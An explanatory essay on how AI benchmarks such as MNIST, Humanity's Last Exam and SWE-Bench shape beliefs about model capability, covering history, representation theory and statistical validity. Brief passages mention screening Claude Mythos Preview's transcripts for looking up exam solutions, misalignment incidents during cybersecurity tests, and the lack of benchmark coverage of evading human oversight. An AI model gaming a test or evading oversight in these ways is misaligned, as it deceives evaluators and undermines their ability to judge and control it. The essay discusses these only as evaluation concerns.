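# How evaluation benchmarks shape what developers and regulators believe about AI capabilities

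## What an AI benchmark is and who relies on its scores

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. The score is usually a percentage. Developers publish scores when they release a model and use them to guide their research. Journalists and investors treat them as a measure of who is ahead, and regulators have started to use them in deciding which models to monitor. Nearly all of these people care about capability, meaning what a model would reliably do under stated conditions. A score records only what the model did on one set of tasks with one setup of the software around it. Most disputes about benchmarks concern what a score shows about capability.

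### The four components, worked through on handwritten digits

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the method roughly as a competition in which model builders may do anything they like with the training data, and researchers rank the resulting models on separate test data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides the method into four components: a learning problem, which fixes what the model has to predict; a dataset with a training part and an evaluation part; a metric, which turns the model's answers into a score; and a public leaderboard, which ranks the models. It illustrates these with MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits.

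A model tested on MNIST has to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) describes the dataset as 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels by 28. The digits came from an older collection by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the images again. Had they kept the groups apart, a score would have measured how well a model trained on employees' handwriting can read students' handwriting, which is a different and probably harder task.

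The metric is the share of test images that the model gets wrong:

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test images, xᵢ is an image, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer and yᵢ is the correct digit. ℓ is 0 when the answer matches the correct digit and 1 otherwise. A model that misclassifies 70 of 10,000 images has an error of 0.7%.

Yann LeCun, one of the benchmark's creators, kept the leaderboard on his personal website. In February 1999 its error rates ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of small neural networks. A second entry for the same linear classifier showed 8.4% error because its users had first straightened the slanted digits. Even on this simple test, a score depended on how the data was prepared as well as on the method. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in 10,000, and researchers regard the problem as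 solved.

### How a funding tool became the method of a field

Early AI researchers promised a great deal. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that in 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a visual system. After years of disappointment, DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of this work, had no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress.

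In the late 1980s, DARPA adopted the common task framework. It replaced grand claims with a concrete problem, gave everyone the same data, and scored the entries on data that the entrants had not seen. Barocas and colleagues trace the idea to a programme manager, Charles Wayne, who wanted to get speech recognition funded when sponsors had grown wary of AI. The resulting dataset, TIMIT, held about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences. A prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already split into training and test parts. The linguist Kenneth Church later called Wayne's project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". He also noticed that researchers who had objected to two tests a year began to test themselves every hour.

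Historical accounts do not quite agree on how these tests affected the field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that DARPA's 1987 speech benchmark helped cause a funding winter, because the leading AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. Barocas and colleagues put the winter earlier and credit Wayne's tests with restoring funding. Both could be right if the systems that lost were built from hand-written rules and the money went to statistical ones. Consistent with this, Freiesleben and Zezulka say that the framework fostered the move from symbolic AI to machine learning.

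Competitions later refined the hidden test set. For the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, Netflix withheld about three million film ratings. It used half for the running leaderboard and the other half to pick the winner, so a team gained nothing in the final judging by merely tuning its entry to the leaderboard. After a neural network won on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, in 2012, money and attention returned to AI on a large scale. By then, researchers normally justified a new algorithm by showing that it beat the previous best score. Benjamin Recht, who has been a machine learning researcher for nearly 25 years, argues in *Benchmarking Culture* that the field has no foundation other than evaluation, and he means this as a description rather than a complaint.

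### From labelled images to exams and agents

MNIST comes with its own training data, but most benchmarks for language models supply only the test questions. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, chosen long before anyone picks a test. This creates a new hazard, called contamination, in which the training data may already contain the test questions or their answers.

The best-known benchmarks of this kind resemble school or university exams. A hard recent example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. It has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. One question is about the tendons attached to a small bone in a hummingbird's tail, and another asks for the closed syllables in a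 verse of the Psalms. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short exact answer. An AI model called o3-mini marks the answers, because a correct answer can take several forms, such as a fraction or a decimal. The organisers keep a separate set of questions private to check whether models have merely been fitted to the public ones.

Exam-style benchmarks test a model's answers, but developers now sell AI models as agents, which carry out many steps of work by running code or using other software, so newer benchmarks consist of jobs to finish. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists several from November 2026, including FrontierSWE v2 for coding, AutomationBench for business workflows and Terminal-Bench-Science for scientific research. METR, a research group in Berkeley, measures each software task by how long a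 human programmer needs for it, then estimates how long a task an AI model can manage. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

### A score belongs to a whole set-up

To work as an agent, an AI model needs software called a scaffold, which gives it tools and instructions and may allow it repeated attempts. Testers also choose how long the model may think and who or what grades the result. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation, and two competent teams can do it differently and report different scores for the same model.

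A label such as "with tools" can cover many details of how a model was tested. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview on the exam of the same name, reports a score of 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% with tools. Those tools included web search and code execution. The software also compressed the model's working text at intervals so that it could continue for up to 3 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Because open web access makes cheating easier, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam. Another of its models, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers and checked the transcripts for signs that Mythos Preview had looked up a solution. Confirmed cases counted as wrong.

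It is sometimes unclear which model earned a score. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had safeguards that could pass risky-looking requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on scientific questions. The article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* compared how testers handled this. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top where Opus 4.8's answers counted towards its score, but dropped significantly where testers treated a refusal as a failure. A customer who uses both models together may reasonably want the combined score, but someone who wants to know what Fable 5 can do by itself needs a different one.

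### Saturation and Humanity's Last Exam

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the top that it no longer distinguishes between AI models. This happened to MNIST and to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which leading models scored above 90%. Scale AI cites saturation as the reason for building Humanity's Last Exam.

Phan and colleagues made the exam hard by having contributors first put each question to several leading AI models. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers, who cut them down further. The best score on the full exam at the time was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. Phan and colleagues point out that the score was low partly because the filter had removed most of what the models of the day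 could answer. They also warn against reading much into small changes in scores near zero.

Claude Mythos Preview later scored 64.7% with tools, but under a different set-up from o1's.

| AI model | Score | Who ran the test | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | Phan and colleagues | Standard prompt, no tools described, o3-mini as grader |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | Anthropic | No tools, Claude Opus 4.6 as grader |
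| Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Anthropic | Search, code execution and other tools, same grader |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Artificial Analysis | Claude Opus 4.8 as fallback |

The 57-point rise in AI models' scores doesn't compare them under the same conditions, because o1 had no search engine. But tools added only about 8 points for Mythos Preview, which scored 56.8% without them, so most of the gain is very likely real improvement in answering such questions, though these rows don't show its exact size.

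At these scores, the exam can still separate models, though it is approaching saturation. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. They also said in advance that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show that a model can do research independently.

When a benchmark's score is a length of time, saturation can show up as a wide confidence interval. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left METR little evidence for setting an upper limit. Lee concludes that the model was clearly better than its predecessors, but that nobody could say by how much.

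### Who reads the scores

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 56.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 65.5%. People in different jobs use a score like this for different purposes.

The 13.6 points gained since Fable 5.1 could come from better training data, a better algorithm or more time for the model to think, and a researcher cannot tell which from the score. Researchers still depend on benchmarks. Hardt (2024), in *The emerging science of benchmarks*, calls them the keystone of the machine learning community and adds that the community knows little about them.

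An executive or investor would be most interested in the 4.4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra. The Hindustan Times presented the results as momentum for Anthropic before its stock market listing. But the ranking depends on the benchmark. On AutomationBench, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 came second with 51.4%.

Buyers have to weigh the score against price and delay. Franzen's (2026) launch report for business readers, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, put the record scores next to a 20% price cut. O'Shei's (2026) *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* gave more detail on cost and speed, using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests. Fable 5.2 led the index with 65, but took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and more than four minutes to produce its first word. O'Shei advises using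 it for work that can run overnight and sending easier jobs to cheaper models. A company that needs a support assistant to reply within seconds could rightly choose a lower-ranked model.

A developer's safety team cares less about rank than about whether the model can do something dangerous. It treats a coding score as a hint about how well the model could hack or how far it could speed up AI research. Scores are only part of its evidence. In the system card (the safety report that comes with a release) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported its strongest cyber results so far. It also raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the next system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the models had not crossed the company's next threshold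 for biological risk, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have crossed it.

Regulators need a threshold they can apply to every company's models, including future ones. Phan and colleagues offered Humanity's Last Exam to policymakers as a common reference point, and a cut-off score on a well-known test is appealing for this purpose. But the score depends on the test set-up, including whether the model can use tools. If a regulator set the threshold at 60% on this exam, Claude Mythos Preview would fall below it without tools and above it with them.

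## Benchmarks and AI models as representations

A regulator who sets a cut-off score on an exam judges an AI model indirectly, by its percentage score on a list of questions. Engineers reason in a similar way when they test a small hull in a tank to learn about a ship, and philosophers of science have long argued about how this works. A map, a scale model or a test is a representational artefact, an object that stands for something else and helps people reason about it. When people use one to gain knowledge, it is also an epistemic tool, and its design determines which questions they can use it to answer.

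An AI model may represent something, as a program for spotting skin cancer might represent moles. Whether a benchmark represents the AI model is a separate question.

### Resemblance and use

On a common view, we learn about part of the world from a scientific model because the model resembles that part, which is called its target. Knuuttila (2011), in *Modelling and representing*, examines the most exact version of this view, in which a model and its target must have the same structure. This means that each part of one matches a part of the other, and the matching preserves the relations between the parts.

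Knuuttila lists several problems with the idea that a model represents something by sharing its structure. Sameness of structure is symmetric, but a city does not represent its map. A model with the wrong structure would represent nothing, so there could be no inaccurate models. Structure also does not determine what a thing represents, since we can learn nothing from the symbols of an extinct civilisation unless we know how to interpret them. A looser notion of similarity avoids some of these problems, but then somebody has to decide which similarities matter and how close they must be.

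Many philosophers therefore held that nothing represents anything until someone uses it to. Knuuttila is sympathetic, but thinks this explains little about how we learn from models. The artefactual account focuses instead on how people build and handle models. In *Models as mediating instruments*, a chapter first published in 1999, Morgan and Morrison (2010) had already described scientific models as instruments for learning about both theories and the world. Knuuttila adds that a model has to be a concrete thing that people can work on, and that people often simplify it deliberately to make one question manageable. In *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, Knuuttila (2020) calls models "erotetic devices", or devices for answering a question.

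In *Models as Epistemic Tools in Engineering Sciences*, Boon and Knuuttila (2009) argue that a model is valuable for the reasoning it allows rather than for its accuracy as a picture. They give an example in *How do models give us knowledge?* (2011). In 1824, Sadi Carnot described an ideal heat engine, assuming that heat is never produced or consumed. Physicists later rejected the assumption, but the ideal engine still helped them work out what absolute temperature is.

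A benchmark score hardly resembles an AI model. The resemblance that matters is between the test's tasks and the work people want done. The artefactual account fits benchmarks better than one based on resemblance. The makers of MNIST narrowed the problem of reading to naming one digit at a time, which made it possible to answer with a number. Anthropic learned from changing one condition when it ran Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools. The fit is imperfect, because people learn from a scientific model largely by altering it, whereas they keep a benchmark fixed and change the AI model. This makes a benchmark more like a measuring instrument. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat benchmarks as measurement tools that can also serve as epistemic tools if certain validity conditions hold.

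### Does an AI model represent anything?

Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* addresses this question for machine learning models used in science. The worry is that these models work nothing like the things they are about. For example, one well-known skin cancer classifier converts photographs shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels into arrays of colour values and looks for patterns in them, regardless of the biological causes. Tamir and Shech argued that such processing can undermine the claim that the classifier represents its target.

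Sullivan replies by comparing AI models with toy models, the very simple models scientists use to explore an idea. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, residents of a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and even a mild preference produces a segregated board. No real city works like this, since moving on the board is free and the model leaves out institutional racism. But someone who knows how to interpret the board can correctly conclude from it that a weak preference makes a city susceptible to segregation. On the interpretive view of representation, that is enough for the model to represent cities. Similarly, a colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama supports the same conclusions about him as a normal one if the viewer knows to invert the colours. The classifier can likewise still represent moles when their photographs are shrunk.

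It is hard to know how to interpret an AI model. Boge argues that the internal parameters of a deep neural network have ambiguous meanings at best, and none at worst. Sullivan answers that we only need to interpret higher-level facts, such as which features contributed most to a decision, and that researchers have techniques for finding these. But Sullivan grants that the right interpretation may be unknown in a particular case. This weakens the comparison with Schelling's board, where anyone can see what is happening. Sullivan also argues that even an AI model that represents nothing may show scientists how something could happen, which gives them a hypothesis to test.

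In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini prefer to compare AI models with phenomenological models, which capture regularities in measurements without deriving them from a theory. They describe a trained AI model as a very complicated curve fitted to data. People can build one with little theory of the subject, but they need theory to interpret and use it.

Benchmark users do not need to settle this dispute. The skin cancer classifier reportedly identified melanoma better than dermatologists did. A tester can check this by comparing its answers with the correct diagnoses, and the result is the same whether or not anything inside the classifier stands for a mole. The dispute matters much more to a dermatologist who hopes to learn something new about melanoma from the classifier.

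### What a benchmark represents, and as what

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a research community takes to represent particular tasks or abilities and uses to compare methods. On this definition, people can learn much about an AI model from its score only if the dataset represents a task and the task represents an ability.

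In *Targeting the Benchmark*, Schlangen (2020) distinguishes a task's description from the dataset used to represent it. In speech recognition, an example from *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), the task is described as transcribing the speech in the input, while the dataset is a finite collection of recordings and their transcripts. Schlangen points out that accurately captioned pictures of giraffes would be a good dataset for giraffe description but a poor one for image description in general.

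Sometimes the mismatch is harder to see. In visual question answering, an AI model has to answer questions about pictures. After researchers released the first large dataset for this task, others found that AI models could perform competitively without seeing the pictures, because the wording of the questions gave away many of the answers. A later team built a less biased dataset, but the description of the task stayed the same throughout.

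Inferring a capability from success at a task takes a further argument, which Schlangen says researchers usually leave implicit. Suppose that an agent needs a set of capabilities C_T to be good at task T, and that competent language users have the set C_L. If C_T ⊆ C_L, meaning that competent language users have every capability the task requires, then an AI model that masters the task has acquired some of their capabilities.

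The weak point is the assumption that a task needs a certain capability. People may need that capability, while an AI model does the task by picking up statistical patterns that no person would notice. The same score would then mean different things for a person and an AI model. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that testers have inherited assumptions from human testing that do not fit AI models. For example, small, harmless changes to a question can markedly alter an AI model's performance.

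A representation also shows its subject as something. A cartoon that shows a politician as a bulldog ascribes certain qualities to him. Frigg and Nguyen (2017) discuss this idea, called representation-as, in their survey of theories of scientific representation. In their version, DEKI, a model denotes a target and displays certain properties. A key translates these into other properties, which the user ascribes to the target. Under DEKI, a score on Humanity's Last Exam denotes an AI model and displays a share of correct answers. The key might translate that share into expert-level knowledge, which the reader ascribes to the AI model.

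Most disagreements about a score are about the key, in DEKI's sense. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses a modest key, limiting its claims to closed questions with checkable answers. A headline that treats the same score as a measure of intelligence uses a much bolder one. DEKI and the artefactual account are less opposed than they look. *Representation and artefactualism* (Sartori 2026) defends DEKI against artefactual critics but amends it in response to some of their objections.

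Raji and colleagues object above all to benchmarks that claim to be general. The lead creator of ImageNet called it an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", and GLUE, a collection of English-language tasks, has "general language understanding" in its name. Raji and colleagues compare these benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the world. It has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They do not deny that the benchmarks are useful, but they also argue that the makers chose tasks for convenience when they should have started from a theory of vision or language.

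Their objection that any dataset is finite seems weaker. A poll of a thousand voters is also finite, but it can represent a country quite well because pollsters know who the voters are. Nobody has a comparable list of everything that counts as understanding language, so nobody can sample it fairly.

### The argument from selection

These ideas lead to an argument that benchmarks narrow what their users think about:

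1. The people who build a benchmark select some behaviours to test and leave out the rest.
2. The score describes an AI model in terms of the selected behaviours.
3. Developers, buyers and regulators reason about the AI model with that description.
4. So whatever the tasks leave out drops out of their reasoning.

Benchmark builders select what to test, and their selection is lopsided. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks with easily graded answers, which human experts can do within several hours and do better than AI. Most of these criteria concern what is practical to test, and none concerns which abilities matter most. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage,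 61.6% went to the tendency to make things up and 31.2% to reliable performance. None went to evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Selection can also be a strength. On Knuuttila's account, a tool that leaves most things out may answer its one question better. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) defends benchmarking in a similar way, arguing that benchmark builders should start from questions about how AI will affect the world, then look for tasks that help answer them.

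Johnson (2026) goes further in *Measuring the Machine*, arguing that measuring instruments help create what people observe with them, so benchmarks shape what AI models appear to be as well as measuring them. For example, a Mercator map is accurate by its own rules, which keep angles correct but stretch areas near the poles. In 2022, Johnson also asked LaMDA, a Google language model, about the importance of family, using several wordings with nearly the same meaning. Small changes, such as "unimportant" for "not important", produced different answers, so LaMDA may have had no stable view on families for a test to find.

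This is good evidence about an early AI model's values, but it doesn't carry over to every benchmark. Some benchmark questions have answers that don't depend on the benchmark, such as how many tendons attach to a bone in a hummingbird's tail. *Futures that benchmark-driven AI cannot see* makes a similar distinction between questions about AI that facts about the world can answer and questions that people have to settle by deliberation, such as what counts as "aligned" or "safe". Even where the facts are fixed, the answer key can be wrong. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, from the University of Washington, describes using AI models to check experts' answers, because a model's apparent error may be a fault in the benchmark.

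Many people who use benchmark scores describe an AI model with a much vaguer label than the behaviours selected for the test. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) criticises some benchmarks for not explaining what their scores capture, and others for relying on labels such as "reasoning" as if the meaning were obvious. But Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports that experts have almost no consensus on what reasoning in AI is. According to *Measuring what matters*, about half of benchmarks test abstract phenomena of this kind without a clear and uncontested definition.

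The argument from selection is stronger when a score is reported under a broad label. A buyer who reads that an AI model scored 65% on reasoning may assume that the test covered contract law, even if every question was about chemistry. Reporting that the model correctly answered 65% of a set of chemistry questions would prevent that mistake.

How much people rely on these descriptions depends on what other evidence they have. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) reports that for a time people used scores to set an upper limit on what AI could do. They reasoned that if the best AI models failed a test of a dangerous capability, they did not yet pose that danger. This reasoning depended heavily on the choice of tasks. But *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) notes that practitioners often build internal tests, which they find more relevant than public benchmarks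 and rarely share. Organisations without the staff to build their own tests have to use whatever is available, so a small company choosing a chatbot relies more on public benchmarks than the laboratory that built it does.

The conclusion is also too strong, because people overlook what the tasks leave out only if they don't learn about it in some other way. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour because of incidents during tests, not because of a benchmark score. In the analysis of 194,955 questions, researchers noticed an omission themselves. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) says that benchmark design decides what researchers recognise as progress and which limitations of AI stay invisible, though it would be more accurate to say that these limitations become harder to see. An ability that no benchmark covers has no score to put on a chart, so anyone who worries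 about it has to make the case from incidents, experiments or theory.

### One AI model as exam candidate, programmer and freelancer

Suppose a company tests one AI model on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam presents it as an exam candidate. SWE-Bench presents it as a programmer, giving it real bug reports from software projects and counting a repair if the software then passes a set of tests. SWE-Lancer presents it as a freelancer, giving it software jobs that clients paid people to do, so testers can express its score in money earned.

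The exam shows what the AI model knows and can work out, but not whether the model can find a question worth asking, because every question is already written and has a known answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist quoted in an article by the University of Sydney (2026), similarly objects that no static test captures people's ability to take on questions that nobody had imagined.

When tested as a programmer, the AI model has to make a real change to existing software, which is closer to what a programmer does at work. But someone else has already found and described the bug. A repair that passes the tests also gets the same score even if the next programmer would find it hard to read.

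Comparing the AI model to a freelancer puts a price on each job. Prices make the comparison vivid to an executive and give large jobs more weight than small ones. But a price reflects what a client would pay a person, which may have little to do with how hard the job is for an AI model. The word "freelancer" also suggests someone who finds clients, argues about what they want and deals with complaints, whereas the AI model in this test receives ready-made jobs.

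People see some of these pictures of AI more often than others. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) counted 57 uses of SWE-Bench, 56 of Humanity's Last Exam and only 3 of SWE-Lancer. Someone who follows AI through published scores will therefore mostly see it presented as an exam candidate or a programmer.

Knuuttila recommends comparing scientific models that have different constraints, and comparing the three benchmarks helps in the same way. If an AI model did well on the exam but badly on the paid jobs, the company would learn something it couldn't learn from either score alone. But the three benchmarks share some gaps. In each, someone has already defined the problem and supplied a way to check the result. None would show whether the AI model tries to evade human oversight, and neither would a fourth benchmark built the same way.

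### A benchmark as a sample or a contest

Benchmarks began as a way to choose a computer. Raji and colleagues trace them to reports in 1962 that compared machines on typical jobs, and by 1976 the US government was using such tests when it bought computers. A buyer ran the same work on several machines and chose the one that did it best, without needing a theory of what the machines could do in general.

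*Sionna Bench* (2026), a set of benchmarks for wireless communications, still uses the word in this way. It adopts Sim and colleagues' definition of a benchmark as a test for comparing alternative tools or techniques, made up of a comparison worth making, a performance measure and a sample of tasks. An engineer who wants the best method for a certain kind of radio signal can run the candidates on examples of that signal and pick the one that performs best. *Data and its (dis)contents* also treats this as the easier case. If people want the task done for its own sake, the test only has to match the real use and contain data like what the system will encounter. Its builders need to show a link to a wider capability only if they claim one.

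The objection is right about a lot of ordinary benchmarking, and is a good reason not to read a theory of intelligence into every leaderboard. But the examples in a benchmark still represent a wider set of cases. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) describes benchmarks as proxies built from a sufficiently representative set of examples, and the engineer's radio signals likewise stand for signals that the equipment will receive later. This is a limited kind of representation, with no claim about hidden abilities, but the engineer still relies on it. If the test signals come from open countryside and the equipment will be used in a city, the method that does best in the test may be the wrong one to buy.

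A benchmark used purely as a contest doesn't need to represent anything outside the test. Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 on AutomationBench, and this is true regardless of what the tasks represent, just as a chess champion has won the title whether or not chess has anything to do with intelligence. That result is enough to award a prize, but not enough for a regulator who sets a cut-off at 60%. The regulator compares each AI model with a fixed score rather than with its rivals, and chose that score because of what models above it might do outside the test.

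## From a score to a claim: validity

A regulator who treats a score of 60% as a warning sign is drawing a conclusion about what an AI model might do outside the test. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score. The idea comes from psychology, where testers cannot directly observe properties such as intelligence or anxiety, which psychologists call constructs, and have to infer them from people's answers.

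### Validity in psychological testing

In the first half of the twentieth century, testers treated validity as a fixed property of a test and expressed it as a statistic. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, they asked whether test scores agreed with other measures. For example, a university could compare entrance exam scores with students' later marks, and a high correlation would make the exam valid.

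This approach needs something trustworthy to compare the scores with. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) recount in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a committee of the American Psychological Association worked from 1950 to 1954 on what testers should investigate before publishing a test, and settled on four types of validity. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later result, and concurrent validity is how well it matches a result from the same time. Content validity depends on whether the questions cover the subject fairly. The committee's main innovation was construct validity, for cases where no outcome or list of questions can settle whether a test is valid. For example, someone who designs an anxiety test has no definitive record of who is anxious to check the scores against.

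Cronbach and Meehl wanted testers to set out a theory connecting the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this a nomological network, or "lawful network" in the translation Trochim gives in *The Nomological Network*. A theory of anxiety might predict that people with high scores sleep badly before exams, and that the scores correlate only weakly with vocabulary. Predictions that come true support both the test and the theory, but if one fails, either the test or the theory could be wrong.

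Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that construct validity is the only type of validity and that the others are kinds of evidence for it. He also thought that testers have to justify how people use a score as well as how they interpret it, taking the consequences into account. For example, an exam could measure arithmetic well and still be a bad way to select nurses.

Philosophers still disagree about what can be called valid. On the correspondence account, validity is a property of the test, which is valid if, for instance, differences in the construct cause differences in the scores. On the argument-based account, which the measurement theorist Michael Kane developed, validity is a property of the conclusion someone draws from the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two accounts are compatible but use the second for benchmarks. The second suits benchmarks well because the same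 exam score can be good evidence that an AI model answers closed questions correctly but poor evidence that it can do research.

Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists meet their field's own standard of testing measures against a nomological network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. AI researchers who borrow a psychological test may therefore be using one that was never properly validated for people.

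### Five steps from a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise their scheme in one line:

M(F) ∧ A → I

F is a set of AI models, M(F) is their measured scores, A is a list of assumptions and I is the conclusion. M(F) and A together imply I, so someone who accepts the scores but rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one assumption.

To use the scheme, a researcher states the intended conclusion precisely and lists the conditions that would make it follow. The researcher then looks for evidence for and against each condition and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. An ambitious conclusion usually needs several smaller inferences. Kane compares these to the spans of a bridge, because if one fails, the argument for the conclusion fails too, however strong the others are.

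| Inference | What someone concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The AI model would score about the same on new cases from the same source | The test data are independent of the model; the cases are random draws from one source; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about others |
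| Conceptualisation | It performs this well at the task in general | The benchmark captures the task; the data represent its categories; the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | Nobody could do much better | The models are diverse and the dataset is large; the data include the relevant information |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule serves its purpose; it is fair to different groups; it has no harmful wider effects |

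These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. A researcher may need only a weaker version, especially for a modest conclusion.

### Generalisation and sampling error

Generalisation is the best understood of the five. The error formula in the handwritten-digits example gives the empirical error, R̂(f), which is the average error on the test data. What people want to know is the expected error:

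R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X and Y are a new case and its correct answer, ℓ is the same error measure as before, and E is the average over all the cases the same source could produce. For the digits, R(f) is the share of images that the model would misread if the same people went on writing digits forever. Nobody can observe R(f), but if the three conditions for generalisation hold, R̂(f) is a good estimate of it by the law of large numbers.

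A benchmark score estimates a model's true success rate more precisely when the benchmark has more tasks. Suppose an AI model solves 80% of 500 tasks. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. The model's true success rate could easily be anywhere from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks.

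When people compare two AI models, both scores contain sampling error. If each model attempted its own random set of 500 tasks and both scored around 80%, a lead would have to exceed about 5 points to be distinguishable from that error. Models usually attempt the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. The comparison then depends on the tasks where their results differ. Suppose model A solves 40 of the 500 tasks that B fails, and B solves 30 that A fails. A leads by 2 points, but the margin of error on that lead is about 3.3 points, so it may be due to chance. If A instead solves 10 tasks that B fails, and B solves none that A fails, the lead is still 2 points but the margin of error is only about 1.2.

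Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Fable 5.2 by 2.5 points on AutomationBench, a gap that could easily be noise on a benchmark of 500 tasks. A reader who sees only the two percentages cannot tell whether the gap reflects a real difference or noise. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what matters* came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

The margin of error also depends on the assumption that the tasks are a random sample. Only 17.1% of the same benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% used only data that was readily available. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so the questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Language models struggle with larger numbers, and adding more AIME questions would shrink the margin of error without revealing this weakness.

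### ImageNet, built a second time

On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. Researchers took this as progress on image classification in general. But they had been adjusting their models to the same test images for years, so the test may no longer have been independent enough to measure generalisation. The models might have become good at classifying those particular photographs rather than new ones.

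Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the ImageNet test set to check whether models would be as accurate on new images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to confirm what each picture showed. The models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the 10,000 new images. The best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain only about 1 point of the drop.

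If years of adjustment had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their builders had the longest time to adapt to the old images. In fact they lost slightly less. The results lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder, although they could not rule out a form of overfitting that hurt every model equally.

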